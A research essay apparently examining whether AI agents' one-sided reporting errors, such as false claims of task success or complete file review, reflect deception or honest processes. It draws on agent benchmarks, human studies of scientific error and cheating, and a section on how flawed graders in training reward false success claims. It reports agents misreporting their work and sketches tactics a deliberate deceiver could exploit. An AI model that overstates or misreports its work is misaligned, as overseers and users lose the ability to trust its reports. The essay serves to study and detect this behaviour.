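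Underclaims could have turned up in this sample, but the labeling rules made overclaims easier to find. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. An underclaim, such as a false statement that a test had failed, could meet the first condition. Only overclaims could meet the second, so a report could be far too cautious and still count as faithful. The researchers did not separate the unfaithful claims into overclaims and underclaims. Doing so would test the second premise with relatively little extra work, because the claims have already been compared with the records.

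They do propose an experiment that includes underclaims, though they have not yet run it. An evaluator would compare an overstated report, an accurate one and one that hedges too much, all describing the same completed work. They argue that without the overhedged report, a scoring system could reward agents for leaving things out.

Users' accounts on Reddit provide examples but no usable rate. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, misrepresented work makes up 10.3 percent of the 6,623 failures that users described. This category covers agents that report actions they never took, so it excludes underclaims by definition. A neighboring category, for agents that misstate what tools they have, does include an underclaim by an agent that told its user it couldn't send email, although it had a connection to Gmail. People evidently do complain about goal-opposing errors when those errors stop the work. But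 the number of complaints about a failure is a poor guide to how often it happens. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers had almost no correlation with the frequencies on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03).

### Counts that run in both directions

The closest thing to a count of errors in both directions comes from agents that end a task by declaring success or failure. The weaker of the two desktop agents that Kumar and colleagues tested is the most informative, because it regularly gave both answers. It declared success 214 times, 118 of them falsely, and declared failure 142 times. It also solved 17 tasks without claiming success. Only five runs ended with neither answer, so at least 12 of those 17 must have ended in a declared failure. The agent therefore made about 7 to 10 false claims of success for every false claim of failure.

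After correction for unequal opportunities, false successes were still three to four and a half times as common. The second premise holds for this agent, though by a smaller margin than the raw count suggests.

The stronger agent never declared failure. A broader count of underclaims would include the 23 tasks it completed without claiming success, because silence understates what it did. The ratio of false successes to underclaims would then be 64 to 23, with false successes on 90 percent of the tasks it failed and underclaims on 8 percent of those it completed. Because the agent's instructions discouraged it from declaring failure, this ratio is weaker evidence about the model than the weaker agent's ratio. In Advani's study, even the agents that sometimes reported failure never did so falsely, so all their errors favored the goal.

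All of these counts cover only the one-word verdict an agent gives at the end of a task. No study appears to have counted underclaims about the details in a work report, such as which files the agent read, which tests it ran and what they showed. One-sidedness is well supported for agents' final verdicts but remains a plausible guess for the contents of their reports.

### What the agent's own record adds

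An agent that wrongly declares a task finished may believe that it is, perhaps because it overestimated its own work or trusted a misleading message from a tool. Advani found that false claims of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. An agent that stops this early may not have seen any sign that it failed.

Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for false reports in OverclaimBench, because the record of which files an agent had opened was in its context when it wrote the report. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 sometimes passed part of the reading to subagents, which are helper agents that report back to the main one. In the 85 cases where these two models worked without subagents and left files unopened, they explicitly claimed a complete review 63 times.

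An honest mistake is somewhat more plausible when subagents do the reading. The researchers pooled the files that the main agent and its subagents had touched, so a main agent could have relied on a subagent's summary and never seen the record that contradicted its claim. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs on six models, they required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. Among incomplete reviews, explicit overclaims fell from 60.5 to 50.3 percent, while unmentioned gaps rose from about 20 to 44 percent. A main agent that didn't know which files its subagents had skipped would probably leave more gaps unmentioned. But the incomplete reviews in the two conditions may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that explanation.

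Even when the main agent did all the reading, the record contained no line stating that it had missed 46 files. To learn that, the agent would have had to compare a list of the files with its own tool calls. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested an easier situation, in which the model could plainly see that a tool had failed. Six models still reported false success in 22.8 percent of responses under the baseline instructions, and they invented details in 28.3 percent.

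Those averages combine very different results. Among the first three models tested, the false-success rate was 85.0 percent in scenarios that forced a choice and close to zero when the prompt was neutral, urgent or suggested an expected answer. Each condition used different scenarios, so the wording of the prompt may not account for the whole gap. Still, neutral prompts produced almost no false reports when the failure was plainly visible, while OverclaimBench's neutral prompts produced hundreds when the agent had to work out what it had missed. The two studies differ in models and tasks, but we would expect this contrast if many overclaiming agents never realized they had missed something.

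Agents can work out how much they have read. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line. It gave the number for each folder and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review. According to the transcript, it had opened all 74. The same model explicitly overclaimed in 36 other runs, and a general inability to keep track of its reading can't explain those overclaims. But an agent that can check its record may not do so every time it writes a report.

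*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that tried to repair a database setup and assured the user that the missing tables would now exist. The agent reexamined its setup routine only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. The agent could have found this fault before reporting success. Its later admission shows that it recognized the error once challenged, but not whether it had noticed anything earlier.

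A model can misdescribe a text even when the text is in its context. OverclaimBench gave a model one of the defective proofs by itself and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The paper suggests that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the version it was given, but presents this as an interpretation. Similarly, an agent describing its own work could say that it read everything because review briefs usually include that statement.

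An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows that it noticed a problem. While editing an image, Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent wrote that it might be toggling the same checkboxes repeatedly, and it later declared the task done. Phrases such as "not working" or "try again" appeared in 59 of its 71 failed runs, yet 61 of its 64 false success claims acknowledged no obstacle. But the same phrases appeared in 131 of its 290 successful runs, so an agent that wrote them could reasonably have believed that it had since solved the problem. Kumar and colleagues report no evidence of strategic deception. A false claim would be much harder to explain as an oversight if, just before its report, the agent had named the work it had left undone and then claimed to have done it.

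## One-sided errors in human research and reporting

The argument from one-sided errors assumes that honest mistakes fall on both sides of the truth. Psychologists and historians of science studied the direction of human errors long before anyone audited AI agents. Scientists are convenient subjects because they usually hope for a particular result and leave records that others can check.

### Errors in scientific records

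In *People studying people*, Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) compare systematic error to a grocer's thumb on the scale, which makes every reading too high whether or not the grocer knows it is there. They think that scientists rarely try to distort the truth and that most of their systematic errors are unintentional.

Rosnow and Rosenthal report that one of them tallied the recording errors in a small convenience sample of experiments. The errors favored the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would predict. The sample was not random, and Rosnow and Rosenthal claim nothing about other experiments. But recording errors are among the simplest mistakes, and under the first premise, that honest errors go in either direction, they should not favor the hypothesis. Either honest errors in this sample were one-sided or some of the researchers were cheating, which the tally can't rule out.

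The N-ray affair has the same ambiguity. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Blondlot announced a new kind of ray that intensified reflected light and bent when it passed through aluminum. Many scientists reported seeing the effect, but others had trouble reproducing it. In Richard Feynman's retelling, which Rosnow and Rosenthal repeat, Blondlot gave a demonstration in a darkened room while his assistant called out the intensity for each angle of an aluminum prism. When the lights came on, the physicist R. W. Wood was in the front row, balancing the prism on his fingertips.

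Rosnow and Rosenthal treat the episode as wishful seeing, which is plausible because so many other scientists also reported seeing the rays. But an assistant who was making up the readings would also have kept calling them out after the prism was gone. Wood showed that the readings were wrong, but not why. Independent replication, which Rosnow and Rosenthal recommend as a safeguard against both observer bias and fraud, can likewise show that a result is wrong without showing which of the two caused it.

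Published statistics allow a much larger check because readers can redo part of the arithmetic. A psychology article typically reports a test statistic and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as "significant". Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, examined 281 articles and found that about 18 percent of the results were reported incorrectly. In about 15 percent of the articles, recalculation changed whether at least one result was significant. These errors often matched the researchers' expectations. Bakker and Wicherts also contacted authors to find out how the errors arose.

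Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, automated the check with a program called statcheck. It finds results written in the standard format, recalculates each p-value from the test statistic, and flags any mismatch. A mismatch is "gross" if the recalculated p-value changes whether the result is significant. The program extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 articles and found 3,581 gross mismatches, or 1.4 percent of the results.

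A false claim of significance usually favors the researcher's goal, because most studies set out to find an effect. But a researcher who checks that two groups were alike before treatment hopes for a nonsignificant result. Nuijten and colleagues found gross mismatches in 1.56 percent of the results reported as significant and 0.97 percent of those reported as nonsignificant. The rate was higher for significant results in seven of the eight journals and equal in the other.

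How one-sided the errors are depends on which number the researchers got wrong. Nuijten and colleagues' figures imply about 3,080 false claims of significance and 510 false claims of nonsignificance. If the p-value was wrong every time, about 55,000 results were really nonsignificant, and researchers reported 5.6 percent of them as significant, while about 195,000 were really significant, and researchers reported only 0.26 percent of them as nonsignificant. The rate of errors toward significance was then about twenty times the rate of errors in the other direction.

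The test statistic could instead be the number that was wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of a researcher who types 1.203 instead of 12.03. The reported p-value is correct, but statcheck recalculates it from the mistyped statistic and wrongly flags the result as a false claim of significance. If every mismatch arose this way, the reported verdicts were all correct, and the rates to compare are the original 1.56 and 0.97 percent, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. Without the raw data, nobody can tell which number was wrong, so the mismatches are compatible with either a strong lean or a slight one.

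Statcheck can also produce a one-sided pattern of apparent errors. It assumes every test looked for an effect in either direction. A one-tailed test looks in only one direction and can give half the p-value, so Statcheck may recalculate a legitimate .03 as .06. The program allows for this if the article contains "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". A researcher who described the test in other words would appear to have falsely claimed significance.

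Nuijten and colleagues conclude only that the pattern could indicate a systematic bias. They point out that researchers are more likely to report a p-value of .06 as below .05 than to report .78 that way, so the rates depend on how many results fall near the threshold. In a survey they cite, some psychologists admitted to rounding p-values down to get below .05, though this was one of the less commonly admitted questionable practices. The 3,581 mismatches probably include some deliberate rounding, along with typing errors and mistakes that authors would have caught if the result had disappointed them.

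These records show that one-sided errors are common in a profession where few people would assume that every such error is a lie. They can't refute the premise that honest mistakes fall in both directions, because nobody knows which of the mistakes were honest.

### Morton's skulls

Samuel George Morton (1799–1851), a Philadelphia physician, collected nearly a thousand human skulls and compared the average brain size of the races. For the averages he published in 1839, he filled skulls with seed and measured its volume. Seed gave inconsistent results, so he later switched to lead shot. Morton thought Caucasians were superior to other races, so an error that made their skulls seem larger, or other people's smaller, would have favored the ranking he expected.

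In 1978 the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared Morton's two sets of skull measurements. He calculated that the average had risen for every group he examined, by 5.4 cubic inches for Africans, 2.2 for Native Americans and 1.8 for Caucasians. Seed compresses easily, so Gould suggested that Morton had packed it tightly into Caucasian skulls and loosely into African ones. He inferred bias from the direction of the discrepancy, but thought it was unconscious rather than fraudulent because Morton had published his data openly.

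According to *The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011), Gould offered his account of the packing only as a "plausible scenario", but later authors cited him as having demonstrated that Morton mismeasured skulls. Morton became a standard example of scientific misconduct.

Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published capacities. They judged that he had clearly mismeasured seven, each by more than 5.5 percent. They reasoned that prejudice would have led him to overestimate white skulls and underestimate the others. He would not have classed any of the seven as white, so the four he made too small fitted the alleged bias and the three he made too large went against it. The largest overestimate, of 12 percent, was for an Egyptian skull that Morton considered "Negro". Lewis and colleagues concluded that he had not manipulated his data.

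Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that remeasuring the skulls could not settle the question, because it confirmed only that the shot measurements were accurate, which Gould had already accepted. His evidence was that the gap between the seed and shot measurements differed between groups. An imprecise method, or one that always gave low values, should have affected every group about equally, so in their view the uneven gap remained evidence of unconscious bias in the seed measurements.

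Lewis and colleagues also examined the seed data, but the data were limited because Morton had published both seed and shot measurements of individual skulls only for Native Americans. The changes from seed to shot ranged from a rise of 12 cubic inches to a fall of 10, with no apparent pattern by population. Morton had blamed errors by an assistant.

Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, found more of the missing data. Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalog contained handwritten measurements of at least 51 skulls. Mitchell argues that these measurements were made with seed, and could compare many of them with shot measurements of the same skulls. Gould had been able to compare only group averages for Africans and Caucasians, and had to work out which skulls each average included.

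| Group | Rise in average, Gould's estimate (cubic inches) | Average rise, same skulls (cubic inches) | Skulls measured both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Native American | 2.2 | 2.2 | 111 |
| Caucasian | 1.8 | 3.4 | 22 |

In the recovered data, the Caucasian measurements rose more than the African ones, the opposite of what Gould had inferred. Mitchell found no statistically significant differences between groups once he removed one outlying Malay skull. He thinks the gap Gould found probably arose because Morton borrowed skulls for the 1839 study and never remeasured them. By Gould's own count, Morton remeasured only 18 of the 29 African skulls and 19 of the 49 Caucasian skulls. Gould had therefore compared averages for different sets of skulls.

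Mitchell concludes that the seed errors were large but probably random. Five African skulls are a very small sample, and he allows that Gould's claim may yet prove right, but the known seed data don't support it. Morton had strong prejudices and a method that was easy to manipulate, but on present evidence his errors went in both directions, as the first premise predicts.

Lewis and colleagues also treated the direction of Gould's errors as evidence of bias. When he recalculated the Native American average, Gould used values that were too high for two groups and omitted a third. In another calculation, he wrongly excluded six skulls, all small. These mistakes all made the races look more alike, which was the conclusion he favored. Lewis and colleagues suggested that Gould's analysis was the stronger example of bias. Weisberg and Paul considered the accusation undeserved.

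Mitchell does find bias in how Morton interpreted his measurements. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had published very similar data in 1836. Tiedemann emphasized how much the ranges for different races overlapped and argued for equality and against slavery, while Morton emphasized the averages and argued for a racial hierarchy. An auditor who counted Morton's errors would miss this bias, because emphasizing averages over ranges doesn't make any of the numbers false.

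### Private coin flips and die rolls

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by using a task whose honest results they can predict. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, asked 927 online participants to flip a coin ten times in private and paid them 5 cents for each winning flip they reported. Another 1,209 participants rolled a die and earned between 0 and 50 cents, depending on the number they reported. Honest reports would have earned an average of 25 cents in either task, but participants averaged about 29 cents for the coin flips and 34.5 cents for the die roll.

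The coin-flip average works out to 5.8 reported wins per person instead of the expected 5. If nobody reported a win as a loss, participants reported about one in six losing flips as wins. They could have claimed the maximum payment, but on average they gave up 42 percent of it in the coin task and 31 percent in the die task.

Rahwan and colleagues could show that some participants had cheated, but not which ones. About one in six honest participants would roll the best-paying number by chance. Even ten wins out of ten doesn't prove that a particular participant lied, because an honest person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them, so about one in a group of 927 honest people would.

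The direction of the errors is strong evidence of intent because the die-rolling task leaves little room for honest error. A person who has just rolled a die can see the number, so a biased reading of unclear evidence can't explain much. Some participants may have typed in a number without rolling, but they would have known that the report was misleading. Someone who rolled again after a bad result and decided that the second roll counted is harder to classify.

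### Paying for accuracy or for the number reported

Other experiments make the evidence itself unclear. In a 2015 study, participants saw six dice on a screen and reported the number on the one closest to a cross. Higher numbers paid more. When the second-closest die showed a higher number, participants tended to look at it more. *Visual saliency influences ethical blind spots and (dis)honesty* (Pittarello, Frătescu and Mathôt, 2019) used a similar task with digits instead of dice and added a group paid for accuracy.

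Participants saw the digits 1 to 8 arranged in a circle. A fuzzy, jittery line in the middle indicated the target digit but leaned toward another one, here called the rival. After two and a half seconds, participants reported the target. Thirty people earned 6 cents for each correct answer. Another thirty earned 1 cent for reporting a 1, 2 cents for a 2 and so on up to 8 cents, whether or not the answer was correct.

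The group paid for accuracy reported the target on 73 percent of trials, compared with 47 percent for the group paid according to the number reported. This difference doesn't show whether the errors favored one direction, because people who earn nothing for accuracy may take less care. It is more useful to compare trials on which the rival was higher than the target with trials on which it was lower.

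| Payment | Target reported when rival was higher | Target reported when rival was lower |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 72% | 73% |
| By number reported | 34% | 60% |

When participants were paid for accuracy, they made mistakes about equally often in both situations. This is the clearest human evidence for the first premise, since they had no reason to prefer a high digit or a low one. This group serves the same purpose as the no-gain block in Galil and colleagues' button task.

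When the number determined the payment, the error rate rose by 38 percentage points on trials where the rival digit was higher and by 13 points on trials where it was lower. Carelessness might explain an equal rise in both, but the 25-point difference shows that the payment influenced which errors people made. The difference probably understates that influence, because participants often reported the highest digit on the screen even when the line pointed nowhere near it, which raised the error rate on both kinds of trial.

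This still doesn't show that the errors were deliberate. On some trials, the line pointed exactly halfway between the target and the rival, so nothing on the screen identified the correct answer. Someone who chose the higher digit resolved a tie in their own favor and may not have believed the answer was false. When the line leaned only slightly toward the rival, a participant who hoped for an 8 might have seen it pointing at the 8.

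Pittarello and colleagues tracked participants' eyes to find out when the bias arose. People tended to look early at the digit they would later report, even when it was the wrong one and paid more. The researchers interpret this as an "ethical blind spot", in which people give little attention to information that conflicts with their interests. They allow that blind spots can be unintentional or a way of justifying a choice. Early glances are consistent with both, because the money might have attracted people's eyes before they decided anything, or they might have already decided to report the highest nearby digit and looked for it. Participants paid for accuracy also looked mostly at the digit they went on to report.

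A second experiment gives some reason to think that attention contributed to the errors. Pittarello and colleagues paid thirty more people according to the number they reported, and varied the contrast of the digits. Participants reported the target more often when it stood out more than the rival. Contrast should have mattered less if they had all identified the target and then chosen whether to lie, although a conspicuous target may also make a false report harder to excuse. The effect of contrast was smaller when the rival was higher than the target. The researchers suggest this was because participants reported the target on only 14 percent of those trials overall, which left the rate little room to fall.

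Misperception can't explain every participant's answers. A few participants reported 8 almost every time, wherever the line pointed, and they almost certainly knew that many of their answers were wrong. Pittarello and colleagues call them "brazen liars", and removing them did not meaningfully change the results. But the computer had chosen the target, so these participants may not have expected to fool anyone. Deceptive intent requires trying to make someone believe the falsehood, and they could have treated the task as a game in which pressing 8 paid the most.

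After some of the remaining participants' reports, the experimenters could offer a larger payment for correctly naming the digit that the line had indicated. Someone who had knowingly misreported it would then have a reason to name the correct digit, while someone who had misperceived the line would probably repeat the error.

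## How honest reporting produces one-sided errors

A reporter that never writes anything it believes to be false can still make errors that nearly all favor its goal. The imbalance can come from which results it rechecks, which of several results it reports, which answers its report form allows, how confident it is, or what its tools leave out. Each is an alternative explanation to deceptive intent, and each implies that a different change would make the errors more balanced.

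### Checking bad news harder than good news

Suppose the agent that moves customer records makes 100 random mistakes while reading its logs. Fifty make finished jobs look unfinished, and fifty make unfinished jobs look finished. Before writing its report, the agent rechecks most of the jobs that seem unfinished, because those need more work, and few of the others. It catches 90 percent of the first kind of mistake and 10 percent of the second. The report then contains 50 errors, 45 of which make unfinished jobs look finished. A fair coin flipped 50 times would land heads at least 45 times in about two of every billion attempts. If the agent had caught half of each kind, the report would still have contained 50 errors, but 25 in each direction.

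An agent can make one-sided errors without wanting good news. Rechecking an apparent failure is sensible, and something such as an error message often prompts it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent working in a company's business software. Wrong field names and badly formed requests produced error messages, but poor business choices and policy violations usually didn't. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong.

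Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured uneven checking in models that look for security flaws in code. They gave each model a function, taken from either before or after developers fixed a known flaw, along with notes from an analysis program. Some notes were false. False assurances described missing safety checks as present, and false alarms described existing checks as missing. The model could refute both kinds by reading the function.

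One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in 28 percent. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered its detection of real flaws from 75 to 64 percent. Liu and Gao write that being told a check is present "ends the search". False alarms raised the model's accuracy on fixed code from 67 to 79 percent, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

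The gap may instead arise because absence is harder to establish than presence. Liu and Gao therefore asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, and it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. Difficulty still explains part of the gap. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false assurance for 36 of the flawed versions and every false alarm for 48 of the fixed ones. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances moved verdicts toward their claim by an average of 16 percentage points more than false alarms did. However, the model qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

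These models' task was to judge other people's code correctly, so trusting a false assurance did not help them. How carefully they checked a claim seems to have depended on what kind of claim it was. But if an agent had the same habit when reviewing its own work, it would fail to check the claims that made the work look finished.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents that more often open documents contradicting a suggested answer do not necessarily answer more accurately. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent's checking was even-handed should therefore compare how many mistakes of each kind the checking caught, not how many files the agent opened.

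### Reporting the best of several attempts

Suppose the agent writes ten versions of its conversion script and tests each on a sample of records. Each version would convert 80 percent of all records correctly, but sampling error gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the top-scoring script appears to convert about 83 percent. If the agent reports that figure, it overstates the script's accuracy by about 3 points, although each score was as likely to be too low as too high.

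Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to disappoint them, even when none of the estimates is biased. Their 2007 correction to the paper puts the average disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. Agents often face nearly equal options when they tune a system that already works well. According to *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), differences between candidates near a strong baseline are often within the noise of the evaluation.

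Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. They also scored the results on 600 held-out questions not used for selection. The models' final scores on the selection questions exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when they selected with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they selected with 256.

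GEPA, a published program for improving instructions, also overstated its gains. With 16 questions, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points at sorting questions by type, when the real gain was 19.2. At sorting bank customers' queries, the implied gain was 18.8 points and the real one was 1.2. The loop keeps the highest score, so the overstatement can occur without any attempt to persuade anyone.

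Testing on new data removes this upward bias on average. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 new questions, the reported gains were no longer too high on average, though individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. Liu and Gao also found a smaller gain on new data. The best of four changes to their prompt raised detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent in the first test, but only from 38 to 45 percent on new functions. The gain may have shrunk partly because false assurances did less harm on the new functions. If Liu and Gao had stopped after the first test, they could have published an exaggerated result in good faith.

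Experts often make this mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that 53 of 55 papers examined from the journal *Management Science* relied on an evaluation method prone to it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that two AI systems that run experiments and write papers favored experiments with strong test scores when deciding what to report, but found no evidence that the systems deliberately misused metrics.

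A reader of the finished paper would have trouble noticing the selection. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for this and other flaws. Its accuracy was 51 percent, about the same as guessing, when it had only the papers, and 74 percent when it also had the logs and code. In the script example, the agent could make the selection visible by reporting all ten scores.

### Yes-or-no reports under uncertainty

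Suppose the agent must mark each of 100 tasks "succeeded" or "failed". It correctly estimates that each task has a 70 percent chance of having succeeded, but it can't tell which ones did. If it marks every task "succeeded", it makes about 30 errors, all in favor of its goal. If it marks 70 tasks at random as successes and the rest as failures, it makes about 21 errors in each direction, or 42 in total. Marking every task "succeeded" is therefore more accurate, even though all the errors favor the agent's goal.

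The direction of these errors depends on the agent's odds of success rather than its goal. An agent that correctly puts its chance of success at 30 percent on each of 100 tasks would write "failed" every time, and all 30 of its errors would go against its goal. Even an agent that usually succeeds can report more false failures than false successes. Suppose it correctly puts its chance of success at 90 percent on 50 tasks and 40 percent on the other 50. It would report the first group as successes and the second as failures, which gives 5 false successes and 20 false failures.

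A "not sure" option would remove many of these errors. If the agent used it whenever its confidence was below 80 percent, it would make no false claims about the 100 tasks where its confidence was 70 percent.

Having to declare either success or failure explains less of the one-sidedness in an agent's errors when the agent usually fails. The weaker of Kumar and colleagues' two desktop agents solved fewer than a third of its tasks. If it had known its success rate but couldn't tell which tasks it had solved, it would have made the fewest errors by always declaring failure. Instead it usually declared success, and more than half of those claims were false. If the agent was reporting honestly, it must have overestimated its success.

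### Agents that overestimate their success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) let agents give any probability from 0 to 100 percent instead of a yes or no. Three models each attempted 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read the task and the proposed code change and estimated the chance that the change was correct. It could explore the code but not see the test results. In another condition, the researchers prompted the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

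| Model | Actual success | Predicted in standard review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | about 47% |

Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the predictions for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 percent or higher. Only 11 percent of the predictions for successful tasks put it below 30 percent. Unequal numbers of failed and successful tasks can't explain that difference, because each percentage is calculated within its own group.

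The reviewers had not done the work themselves, and the prompt asked them only for an estimate, so they had little obvious reason to mislead anyone. In a comparison on 25 tasks, Gemini rated GPT's work more highly than its own, and the reviewers were overconfident about both models' work, so favoritism toward their own model probably doesn't explain the errors. Honest overconfidence is a simpler explanation than deception, though the experiment did not separately measure what the models believed.

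Looking for bugs made the estimates more accurate for all three models. On failed tasks, the share of predictions at 70 percent or higher fell from 72 to 45 percent. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85 percent chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix 25 percent, and it did fail. Kaddour and colleagues say that standard reviewers looked for confirming evidence and rarely tried to prove the code wrong, so uneven checking may be one source of the overconfidence.

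For GPT, however, the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates by about the same amount for working code (11 points) as for broken code (12 points). In signal detection terms, GPT's criterion changed but its sensitivity did not. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for broken code than for working code (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude). This suggests they found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

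The overconfidence also depended on when the agent gave its estimate. Three quarters of the way through the tasks, Claude's average prediction was 17 percent, below its actual success rate. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible finished solution may make reviewers too confident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three methods it tested. It proposes that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it, and training may add to the effect.

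Overconfidence makes the problem of yes-or-no reports worse. An agent that succeeds at 30 of 100 tasks but is 70 percent sure of each would report 100 successes, 70 of them falsely. A "not sure" option would prevent few false reports from an agent like Gemini, whose estimates clustered near 100 percent.

### Tools that leave out limits

An agent can also reason correctly from misleading tool output. Suppose the record-moving agent uses a tool that lists failed transfers but stops at 20 records without indicating that the list is incomplete. In 40 of the 200 jobs, more than 20 records failed. The agent repairs every record on its lists and reports all 200 jobs as done. It makes 40 errors, all in favor of its goal, because the cap only ever leaves failures out.

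Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied this kind of defect in a research assistant for a historical archive. One search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)" for a year with 4,772 matching documents. To measure the effect of such wording, Jeffries gave three models the same tool results in a misleading version and a clear one. Each model answered eight questions of each type five times in each version, giving 120 answers per type and version.

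| What the misleading version left out | Overclaims, misleading version | Overclaims, clear version |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 100% | 94% |

Since the models, questions and underlying results were the same, the wording caused the drop in overclaims. The clear versions often added both facts and instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a word was absent, so the experiment doesn't show how much the facts alone would have helped. Jeffries also chose cases that were likely to cause these errors, so the percentages don't indicate how common the errors are in ordinary use.

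The identifier questions asked for the number of a page scan when the tool's output contained only a document number and a link. Only 7 of the 120 answers to the clear version said that no scan number was present. Most of the others gave the document number as the scan number. This error favors the goal because it makes the request look fulfilled. But the clear version was less explicit here than for the other types. In Jeffries's example, it only changed "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]" and didn't say that the scan number was missing. The models may have misunderstood the label or been too ready to supply an answer.

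Misleading tool output can also fool whoever checks the agent. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about search limits, totals and estimates, and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. All three accepted every answer when the output was misleading and rejected every answer when it was clear. In a separate test, the checkers had the missing facts when they judged 46 false answers that agents had written. They still accepted 61 percent when asked whether the answers were supported, but none when asked whether they were correct.

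### Telling these processes apart

The auditor of the record-moving agent could change one condition at a time and see which change reduces the imbalance. If uneven checking is responsible, rechecking the "done" and "not done" jobs equally should reduce it. If selecting the script caused an overstatement, testing that script on fresh records should reduce it, but this would not help an agent that had to guess between "succeeded" and "failed", which needs a "not sure" option. If the tool hid part of the results, a complete list of failures should help even if the agent checks no more carefully.

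Liu and Gao tested one of these remedies by adding a separate step in which deepseek-chat checked every note against the code and then saw which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised its detection of flaws under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not statistically significant. Telling a model to be careful was less reliable, as the failed prompt change showed.

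A deliberate deceiver could exploit each of these processes. It could recheck only unfavorable results, or run scripts until one scored well and report only that one. It could also write "succeeded" on a form with no way to express uncertainty, or cite a list it knew was incomplete. The remedies would make these tactics harder too, so a drop in errors that favor the agent's goal doesn't show that the agent was honest before.

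## Training rewards and motivated reasoning

Training is a likely cause of both uneven checking and overconfidence. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and updates to the model make high-scoring behavior more common. The grader may be a test program, another language model or a person. If it can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, it scores false claims of success as highly as true ones, and training makes the false claims more common.

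### What a flawed grader rewards

In one hypothetical setup, developers train the record-moving agent with a grader that reads each report and spot-checks some of the records. If the job is unfinished, the spot check reveals this 20 percent of the time. A report of "done" earns 1 point, or nothing if the check shows that the job is unfinished. A report of "not done" always earns partial credit of 0.3 points. The table gives the average reward for each report.

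| | Finished job | Unfinished job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports "done" | 1 | 0.8 |
| Agent reports "not done" | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent earns 0.5 points more for a false report on an unfinished job than for a true one. If it finishes 70 of 100 jobs, it earns 79 points by reporting honestly and about 94 by always writing "done".

In one common training method, the model writes several reports on the same job, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four of eight reports on an unfinished job say "done" and score about 0.8, and the other four say "not done" and score about 0.3, the average is about 0.55, so training reinforces the false reports. After enough updates, all eight reports say "done". Even if the developers then improve the grader, training has no honest reports to reinforce.

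To remove the incentive, the developers would have to catch more than 70 percent of unfinished jobs, or subtract more than 2.5 points for each false "done" they catch.

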